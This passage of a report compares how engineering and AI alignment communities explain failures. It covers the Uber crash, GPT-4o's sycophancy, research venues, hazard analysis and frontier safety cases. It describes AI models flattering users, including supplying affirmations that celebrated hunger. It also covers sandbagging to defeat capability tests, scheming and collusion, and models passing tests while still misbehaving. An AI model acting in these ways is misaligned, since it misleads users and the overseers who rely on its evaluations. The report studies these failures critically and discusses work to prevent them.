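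Unlike in Tempe, the requirement existed here. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A requirements engineer would ask why no launch test checked for it. They would also notice that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which OpenAI calls one of its biggest lessons. In D, S ⊨ R, an assumption in D about how people use the product was out of date.

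Writing a better requirement would still be hard, because what people ask for can conflict with what they need. The newsletter cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A rule against this would be easy to write, and most people would support it. Deciding how much encouragement to give a nervous person with a mediocre business plan is harder, and a launch test needs an answer to that kind of question too.

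A safety engineer would begin with a hazard, such as ChatGPT encouraging a vulnerable person to do something dangerous. The software engineer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's second account resembled a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The comparison fits because much of the account is about the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they offered little protection to a well-meaning user whose chatbot agreed too readily.

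On this reading, the testers' unease was the last warning before the release, but it could not block the release. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with behavior, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the live results look good. That rule would have stopped this update, but whether it is a good rule in general depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, which neither account reports. If most updates raise such false alarms, managers will soon start overruling the testers again.

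OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. This would catch more problems only if the company asked the volunteers something new, because real users had already tried the model in the live test and liked it.

### Comparing the two failures

The safety engineers' approach explains the crash best and the alignment researchers' approach explains the flattery best, mainly because the harmful behaviors had different origins. Uber's employees wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed braking, so investigators could find those rules and explain them. GPT-4o's flattery came from a combination of training signals, not from a rule someone at OpenAI wrote, and the company could only say what had probably caused it.

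Requirements engineers and safety engineers can explain a good part of both cases, because both organizations had a warning that did not change the key decision. Uber's operators kept encountering jaywalkers, and OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong. Both times, the favorable evidence was plentiful and easy to count, while the warning came from people's experience. This is a reason to give people a formal way to report such warnings to someone who can stop a test or a launch, whatever the technical cause turns out to be.

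The cases also differ in what people could undo. OpenAI could watch the model in use, recognize its mistake and restore the old version within days, although nobody could take back advice users had already followed. A safety engineer would accept more uncertainty before a reversible release than before a test that can kill someone on its first failure.

### Do the repairs compete?

Most of the fixes these communities would propose can be combined, and no single community would have proposed everything Uber did to resume testing its self-driving cars in December 2018. Uber changed the software, restored the factory braking system, put a second person in the car, began monitoring operators' attention and created a safety department. It also drove the cars no faster than 25 miles per hour.

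Before Uber could leave the factory system on, it had to change the frequency of its own radars and decide which system's braking commands would take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation as before, these last two changes would have cut the speed at impact to a little over 20 miles per hour, even if the car had not predicted the collision any earlier.

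But a car that brakes hard whenever its software predicts a collision will also do so for false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that unnecessary braking had not increased, but it was testing at low speed at the time. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber test car, so sudden stops at 45 miles per hour could injure people too. The safety engineer's repair therefore works much better after the machine learning researcher's repair has reduced the false alarms.

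OpenAI's repairs are more likely to conflict with one another. Removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would weaken the incentive to flatter, but OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the company would also lose useful reports of other mistakes. It could instead give the signal less weight, but it would have to decide how much less.

The company also promised to train its models away from sycophancy and to test for sycophancy before each launch. The test can show whether the training worked only if the people who write the test keep its examples out of the training data. Otherwise, as with the automatic brake and its crash scenarios, a model could learn to pass the test while still flattering people in other ways.

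## Where do the communities publish, and whom do they cite?

Uber and OpenAI both needed repairs that no single community would have proposed. But engineers can borrow another community's ideas only if they come across them, which depends on the conferences they attend, the websites they read and the work they cite.

### What each venue rewards

Requirements engineers meet at the annual International Requirements Engineering Conference. At the 2026 meeting, Bennaceur and colleagues presented REAL in a session on AI. Their talk followed a paper on labeling errors in training data, co-written by an employee of the Swedish company Kognic. A paper can do well there by setting out a process practitioners could follow and demonstrating it on one realistic example, as the REAL paper did. Workshops attached to the conference take earlier-stage work, such as Vogelsang and Borg's interviews with four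 data scientists.

Safety engineers publish at SAFECOMP, a European conference on computer safety that dates from 1979. Its papers typically present a hazard analysis, a safety argument or lessons from an industrial project, and since 2018 it has hosted WAISE, a workshop on AI. Safety engineers also write for the committees that draft standards, because standards strongly influence how companies build safety-critical systems. But standards take a long time to write, and in 2020 McDermid and Jia advised readers who wanted guidance on machine learning to look to researchers instead.

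The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts about 34,000 papers published there between 2020 and 2025, about 6% of them mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. Under the "iron rule" described earlier, authors are expected to beat the best previous result on a shared test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits these conferences with encouraging researchers to share code and report their methods fully, but says that mainstream AI research tolerates occasional failures if average performance is high.

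These standards differ enough that good work in one community can look weak in another. Reviewers at NeurIPS would probably ask why Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare REAL with another method. A safety engineer reading a typical NeurIPS paper might ask which errors remain and whom they could hurt.

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), alignment researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. Some of their work appears at machine learning conferences, as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun study did at ICML in 2022. Much of the rest goes on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. Some alignment researchers also write for LessWrong, a discussion forum, or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work in alignment research must earn the trust of existing members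 before joining the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

### Why alignment researchers often skip peer review

Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023, the computer scientist David Krueger listed other reasons that researchers outside universities had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, nobody wanted to write them, and they were too busy.

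Speed is not a complete explanation, because most machine learning researchers are also in a hurry, yet they still submit their papers to conferences after posting them online. The claim that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague is partly circular, since people who share their work only with colleagues will mostly hear from colleagues.

Still, peer review has faults. Transformer reports that reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and that so many have ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML has condemned the practice. Posts on LessWrong often get detailed comments quickly, but not from safety engineers who don't know the site exists.

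Internal review may be another obstacle for researchers at AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on. Peer review cannot correct for this, because reviewers see only the papers that a company lets its staff submit.

The 2024 study of the community that formed around existential risk examines how such a network grows, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading forum papers on how to make them safer. It concludes that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing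 knowledge. The study deliberately doesn't cover other communities in depth, so it can't show whether this one is more closed than safety engineering, which also has its own events and career paths.

Money also ties the alignment community together. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

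This separation may lead people to solve the same problem twice. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, warned that publishing in blogs and their comments makes ideas harder to share and "reinventing more likely". Language researchers have made a similar complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. The forum post *Alignment Gaps* argues that these newcomers overlook decades of work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified.

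A commenter on *Alignment Gaps* replied that some alignment research is more like engineering than science, so it needs to cite only the earlier attempts that would help readers. The post's author answered that a quick search for closely related work would be enough, so the two positions are close. The complaints are plausible, but they are impressions from people in neighboring fields, and none includes a count of reinvented methods.

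Navaie tried to measure another drawback, the lack of independent checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. The pilot is weak evidence for this because one person read only ten papers. Also, other researchers usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper could not have cited the replication.

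### Meeting without mixing

Safety engineers and AI researchers both run events on "AI safety". In a paper for one such workshop, McDermid and Jia wrote that attendance was too skewed for these events to work as "a meeting of minds". They based this on their own experience and gave no attendance figures. They said that safety engineers' projects were having little effect on AI researchers, and that safety engineers were struggling with the subtleties of machine learning. They blamed this partly on the lack of a common terminology and designed their three-layer model, illustrated with the sepsis case, to provide one. A common terminology would help people who already attend the same events, but it's unlikely to make attendance less skewed.

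Francis Rhys Ward described the same two groups that year in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He had worked on York's program for assuring autonomous systems and was starting a doctorate on how AI can learn human values. In his account, safety engineers set requirements for a particular system and collect evidence that it meets them. Alignment researchers worry about machines smarter than people, and their typical example is a robot that disables anyone who tries to stop it fetching coffee. Ward thought each group could help the other, because safety engineering methods might apply to very capable systems and safety engineers might come to appreciate problems they had not yet met. His account agrees with McDermid and Jia's impression that the groups needed more contact, but it is not independent evidence, because McDermid and Jia drew partly on experience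 of the same York program.

Roytburg and Miller presented their study in 2026 at a newer meeting place, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They praise the conference for bringing safety and ethics researchers together but point out that even its call for papers puts the two subjects in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". The groups work side by side but divide up the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment, so nobody examines how the parts interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from problems that both groups already study, such as transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

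### Three ideas of failure

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier comparison that is closer to the subject of this report, because it examines what each community thinks failure is. It compares AI safety researchers, researchers on fair machine learning, and engineers who design autonomous machines to operate around people. The last group inherited much of its culture from aerospace, so it resembles the safety engineers. The paper doesn't cover requirements engineers.

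Dean and colleagues separate the question of how likely a system is to fail from the question of whether it can fail safely. They say that AI safety researchers concentrate on the first. These researchers want a system whose objective matches human values well enough that it acts properly even in situations nobody foresaw, and if that fails, all they can do is switch it off. Fairness researchers expect some failure because people disagree about what is fair, so they want those affected to be able to challenge a decision, and they sometimes reject a technology altogether. Autonomy engineers try to address both questions by keeping failures rare and adding backups for when they happen.

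The paper applies this to consumer drones. An autonomy engineer would calculate whether a drone could reach a position where it hits someone. A fairness researcher would ask whether its camera recognizes some groups of people less accurately, and might oppose using it for surveillance at all. An AI safety researcher would worry about swarms of drones that misinterpret what people want.

The distinction between avoiding failure and failing safely is useful, but the description of AI safety researchers is out of date. It relies heavily on Stuart Russell's idea of provably beneficial machines, and Gilbert worked at the center Russell founded. Many alignment researchers now plan for failure. The Google DeepMind plan, for example, includes a second line of defense. The comparison is also based on a reading of each field, not a survey of its members.

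### How the choice of sources changes the picture

Researchers who map AI safety research get different results depending on where they search. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, for a total of 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, a typical machine learning concern. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

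The review's evidence is that the topics are similar. Making a classifier robust to noise, for instance, is like making a machine reliable. But a researcher can work on noisy data without reading any reliability engineering, so similar topics do not show that the fields learn from each other. The review also acknowledges leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and so it missed much of the work that least resembles traditional engineering.

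The same team's 2026 study of 3,550 papers took its ethics papers from two conferences. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they collected most of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organizations and from individual researchers. In both projects they excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. This is a sensible way to keep a review manageable, but it would exclude much of what safety engineers write about AI, because they insist on assessing a system in a particular use.

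Juric and colleagues searched more broadly, for topics that included interpretability and fairness. *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the technical papers they found, more than any other journal. The field in these results looks very different from the one presented on LessWrong.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller produced the most detailed figures on separation, although they compare AI safety with AI ethics, not the four communities. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences: four on AI and machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard matches that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

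Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by its keywords. They found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They reported that 83.1% of these links were within safety or within ethics, and concluded that the field was deeply divided.

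The difficulty is that 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in this network, or 51%, were mixed. The paper does not explain how their links entered the 83.1%, but its other figures provide a clue. It reports that 73.5% of the links involving safety researchers were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If those percentages count only two groups, then for every 100 links between safety and ethics there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within a group is then

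(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation seems to have had no third group for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to one side.

If the study had left out mixed authors, 100% of the links would have been within a group, not 83.1%. Under its definitions, someone with only safety keywords and someone with only ethics keywords cannot have written a paper together, because that paper's keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the researchers assigned mixed authors to whichever side they were closer to. If so, many of the links counted as "within safety" or "within ethics" involve people who publish on both, and the study is wrong to describe the 83.1% as links between authors who work exclusively on one.

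The method itself also produces some of the separation it finds. Co-authors share a paper's keywords, so they tend to get the same label, and two people who have only published together always do. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling also removes this similarity between co-authors, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% the similarity explains.

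Their other main finding is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. But the underlying table ranks authors, not papers, and shows how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups pass through the best-connected people.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains passing through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
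| Chains passing through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 5% of researchers still account for 86.4% of the co-authorship chains. Most of the concentration therefore doesn't depend on who works on safety or ethics. It arises because a few prolific people have so many co-authors that they connect almost any two groups.

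The last row is better evidence of a divide, since fewer pairs are connected than chance would predict. But even this gap is modest. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs that cross the divide.

Two papers count as linked if they share an author. These links are probably a better guide to how separate safety and ethics research are than links between authors, because fewer than 10% of papers are mixed and each paper's label depends only on its own keywords. Of the links between papers, 71.2% were within a group, compared with about 50% if two groups of equal size mixed at random. Safety and ethics research therefore seem partly separate, but almost three in ten links cross between them.

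The study provides little evidence about the four communities. It includes no requirements engineering or safety engineering conference. It also can't separate alignment researchers from machine learning researchers, because its safety keywords include "reward hacking", an alignment term, as well as "out-of-distribution" and "validation", which machine learning researchers use routinely. As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, people can also read and cite one another's work without writing a paper together.

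### Who cites whom?

No published study appears to have traced citations among all four communities. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, comes closest. It groups papers by their citations, but it covers three areas within AI safety, so it wasn't designed to measure links with requirements engineering.

*What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by social scientists about 200 papers, maps co-authors rather than citations. The social scientists considered citations hard to interpret because an author may cite a paper to praise it, to attack it or just to be polite, and new papers have had little time to collect them. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less widely than the leading universities. However,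 the social scientists had picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the field's canon, and well-known papers probably have better-connected authors. One commenter noted that a single training program had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection.

A small count can illustrate what a citation study would look for. The table classifies the works cited in the opening sections of two papers, McDermid and Jia's (up to the sepsis case) and Navaie's (up to its comparison of research norms). Each work counts once, under the community whose problem it mainly addresses. Standards for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants count as safety engineering. Documents mentioned only as examples do not count.

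| Cited works | McDermid and Jia (safety engineering) | Navaie (alignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | 0 | 0 |
| Safety engineering | 10 | 11 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 10 |
| Alignment | 3 | 11 |
| Other, such as philosophy of science | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 39 |

This is an illustration, not a finding about the communities. It includes no paper by a requirements engineer or a mainstream machine learning researcher, and some classifications are debatable. For example, a paper that adapts safety cases to advanced AI could count as alignment or safety engineering. Both papers also set out to connect fields, so they probably cite outsiders more often than most papers do.

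McDermid and Jia's main step is to derive a safety requirement for a learned system, and Navaie wants clearer standards for judging claims about such systems, but neither cites requirements engineering in these sections. None of the 58 references in Roytburg and Miller's call for a unified field comes from requirements engineering or safety engineering. All three papers do cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared on arXiv in 2016 and was never published at a conference.

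## What happens when methods cross from one community to another?

The communities mostly publish in different places, but some of their methods have crossed over. AI developers and researchers have borrowed hazard analysis, safety cases and layered defenses from safety engineers, and safety engineers have borrowed statistical methods from machine learning.

### Hazard analysis in AI companies

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine advised or reviewed product teams, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), with a car tire as the example, and another five explaining STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe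 control actions, with a new surgical technique as the example. Participants discussed each method for about ten minutes and described how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before.

They liked the structure, because much of their own work was brainstorming and tests designed from scratch for each project. They also liked that STPA starts from what people could lose, whereas FMEA gave them little help in thinking about how people use a system. But they expected trouble with the early steps. A large model has no separate functions to list, and one researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system.

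Incentives were a bigger obstacle, because companies reward product teams for launches and the people who find a risk often have no power to make a team fix it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The study is good evidence about these obstacles, which the participants knew from their own jobs, but weak evidence about whether the methods would find hazards, since nobody carried out a full analysis.

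FMEA's detection scale also got reversed in the move between communities. The method ranks failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and detection. Engineers normally give the highest detection score to the failures that are hardest to notice, but Rismani and colleagues' list of steps gives it to the easiest. If two failures both score 8 for severity and 5 for likelihood, these steps would give 400 to one that somebody is almost certain to catch and 40 to one that nobody would notice, so a team would work on the wrong one first.

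In a later study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin pumps, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method needed only a few adaptations, which they wrote up as a guideline called PHASE. The main adaptation concerns what counts as a loss. Only two of the 14 losses they listed were death or injury. Seven were performance or business losses, such as wasted time or a doctor's damaged reputation, and five were social harms, such as less privacy or creativity.

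They also struggled to draw a boundary around the model alone, because developers control its design and data but not what it learns. Their diagrams therefore include the people who collect data, train models and use the results. A common problem was that the people who trained a model had no way to send feedback to those who made the dataset.

This shows that someone can apply STPA to quite different AI systems, but not that it works better than other methods, because nobody compared the hazards it identified with those another method would find. The lead author carried out the analyses. Four people tried a draft of the guideline and mainly helped make its wording clearer.

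In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce the work involved by using GPT-4o to help analyze a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the model helped them merge the hazards into 50. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

People still had to decide which hazards mattered. The researchers were pleased to find one they would not have anticipated. The chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. But they designed controls for three other hazards: poor personalization, a lack of central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They were only illustrating the method, but a safety engineer would probably have started with the danger to hikers, since a bad recommendation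 in a storm could kill someone. Merging had also put damage to nature and danger to hikers under one heading, although a weather warning addresses only the danger to hikers.

A newer model would probably produce a better list. But Hong and colleagues had no developers try the process and did not compare it with an expert's analysis, so their study does not show what developers would do with the list. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) also leaves the question of how engineers check AI-generated results to future work. The tools introduce new hazards, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses STPA to look for them. One such hazard is the tool emailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

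*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a trial in which one or two people analyze a single threat. This would take little effort and produce better evidence, especially if the company compared the results with those of its existing process.

### Training data as a specification

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how safety engineers would have to change their process to include learned components. The report treats a component's training examples as its specification, so designers specify how many examples they need and how these should vary, for instance in weather and lighting.

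Designers can estimate how much data they need by plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with more data. Suppose a detector's error rate is 4% with 10,000 images and halves each time the number of images quadruples. Reaching 0.5% would then take 640,000 images. The designers can decide whether to pay for those images or deal with the remaining errors elsewhere in the system.

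They also set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, as Dietterich proposes, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. They choose the mix of training data to meet these targets, so that training does not raise average accuracy by lowering accuracy in rare situations.

Safety engineers also bring the practice of having a separate team do the checking. This team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data, whereas machine learning developers often test on data held back from the collection they used for training. The National Academies count it as a sign that requirements are sound if several teams independently arrive at similar ones, although teams with similar backgrounds could overlook the same thing.

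Treating data as the specification helps designers decide what to collect, but the data can't be the whole specification. If someone forgets to mark a pedestrian in a training image, then according to that specification the detector should ignore her. Engineers can call this a mistake only by comparing the image with a requirement outside the data. The same is true of a classifier in the report that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, because it fitted its examples.

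The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, partly because the statistical methods behind them neglect rare events. The Academies want engineers to verify accuracy throughout the operational design domain.

A standard rule of thumb is that if a component makes no mistakes in n independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 500 scenarios would take about 1.5 million tests without a mistake, which a large company could manage. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, as some safety standards require, would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous operation. Engineers could not do that before releasing a new product, so they would still need backups and other safeguards.

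Engineers can't check some assumptions before release. The report recommends giving each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to handle reliably. Engineers need unfamiliar examples to test the detector, but once they have them, they will usually want to train on them. They can hold some back for testing, but they can't know whether these resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter in use.

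### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) has to show that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm in a particular setting. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), no frontier company had published one by January 2025. Google DeepMind later published one on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
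2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Six outside reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months to test the premises, and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

Google DeepMind had supported the first premise by claiming that people cannot cause severe harm under ordinary workplace oversight. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

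The Knight Capital case is weaker than the reviewers suggest. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, even though it was an accident. If ordinary checks missed an honest mistake, they might also miss sabotage disguised as one, and such sabotage would not obviously require exceptional stealth.

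Google DeepMind supported the second premise with tests in which the model did poorly. Barrett and colleagues judged the results moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests also could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of their complaints matter less, such as the lack of published hazard analyses, but the problem with the first premise remains.

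*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises the broader objection that work on safety cases for frontier models has concentrated on the moment of release. Safety engineers, whose formal use of safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, write them throughout a system's life, from early design until it goes out of service. The paper draws a comparison with aviation, where engineers trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its development, not just because test planes did not crash. Without that process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what a company has already decided.

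The comparison identifies a real omission, but reviewers would learn less about a model from a record of careful decisions than they would about a wing. Engineers can calculate how a change of material affects a wing's strength, but nobody can predict a model's behavior that closely from a change in its training. The example that Feakins and colleagues present as a basic illustration is also incomplete. It is meant to show that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact, but it examines only two dangers, so controlling both would not prove the claim. The two are help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that pretends to be aligned.

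A case that no outsider checks is also less convincing, however well its authors followed the process. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Readers therefore learned that the conclusion was probably right but the company's published evidence was not enough to support it.

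METR saw nonpublic material, while Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from published documents. Neither group had the power to stop a release. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) said companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as auditors do in other industries. This would solve the access problem, but auditors who depend on a company for future work might hesitate to criticize it.

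### Several layers that may fail together

Safety engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A nuclear plant combines reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans, so a serious accident usually requires several protections to fail at once. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have endorsed this principle, known as defense in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how well it works for alignment techniques.

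As with the three copies of a pedestrian detector, the answer depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose that each of two safeguards misses 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same cases, both will miss 10%, and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

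where p is the miss rate of each safeguard and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.9%, almost twice the rate for independent safeguards.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's costs
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
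- a model starts deceiving its developers early in training
- AI systems collude
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways

The table gives the number of conditions that their own summary table marks against each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
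|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI judges the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
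| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, so using both may add little protection over using one. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

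However, counting shared weaknesses does not measure how likely two techniques are to fail together. Two techniques with only one weakness in common could often fail together if that weakness is likely to occur, and dangerous generalization affects six of the seven techniques. The table also marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. By the text's account, it has four weaknesses, which undermines Dung and Mai's case for it as one of the two techniques with the fewest. They call their analysis exploratory.

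They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which are closer to the separate layers of a nuclear plant. Their worrying conclusion therefore applies only to ways of building and training models. Developers could measure directly how often two safeguards already in use fail together by running both on the same 1,000 dangerous cases. If each missed 100 and their misses were independent, about 10 cases would get past both. If 60 did, the second safeguard would add much less protection than its own score suggests. But the test would include only dangers that somebody already knew how to produce.

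### Borrowed words

Khlaaf objects to calling alignment "safety" partly because this lets a company claim to have dealt with safety without asking whom its system might still hurt.

Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful output and then updating the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, because it doesn't measure how well anyone detects or responds to an attack.

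The meaning of "assurance" has narrowed. For safety engineers, it means establishing confidence that risks are low enough, using evidence about the organization and its working methods as well as tests of the product. Barrett and colleagues argue that Google DeepMind's safety case relied on product tests alone, which they say would never be enough in aviation or nuclear power. Khlaaf warns that such terms can mislead if they imply rigor the work lacked.

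The levels that AI companies use in their safety policies could cause similar confusion. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel with safety integrity levels. But an integrity level specifies how reliable a safeguard must be, whereas Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" describe what a model can do. Reaching a critical capability level is a reason for more safeguards, not a reassurance like meeting a high integrity level.

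There are also good reasons to adapt terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that existing risk management standards were written for narrow AI systems, so their vocabulary may not cover everything a general-purpose model can do. It also warns that new practices at AI companies may undermine established ones. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' interviews wanted someone to translate the terms of FMEA and STPA for machine learning, and many valued loose definitions of risk because strict ones might exclude harms from new technology. The analysis of storyboard software would have found no losses to prevent if "loss" had meant only death, injury or damage. Security specialists had themselves borrowed the term "red team" from the military.

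Khlaaf's complaint is strongest when a term implies that somebody did a particular check. Widening "loss" to include creativity misleads nobody about what an analyst did. But a bank's security manager who reads that a model was red teamed may assume that the developer practiced detecting and stopping an attack. The developer could keep the term and avoid the misunderstanding by stating who did the testing, what they tried to make the model do, and whether anyone was supposed to detect the attempts.

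## Which idea of failure do standards, laws and incident databases use?

A developer that uses "red team" loosely may mislead a customer, but the definition of a term in a standard or law can determine whether a company has to prevent something or report it. These definitions also favor some communities' explanations of failure over others.

### Cars that cause harm without malfunctioning

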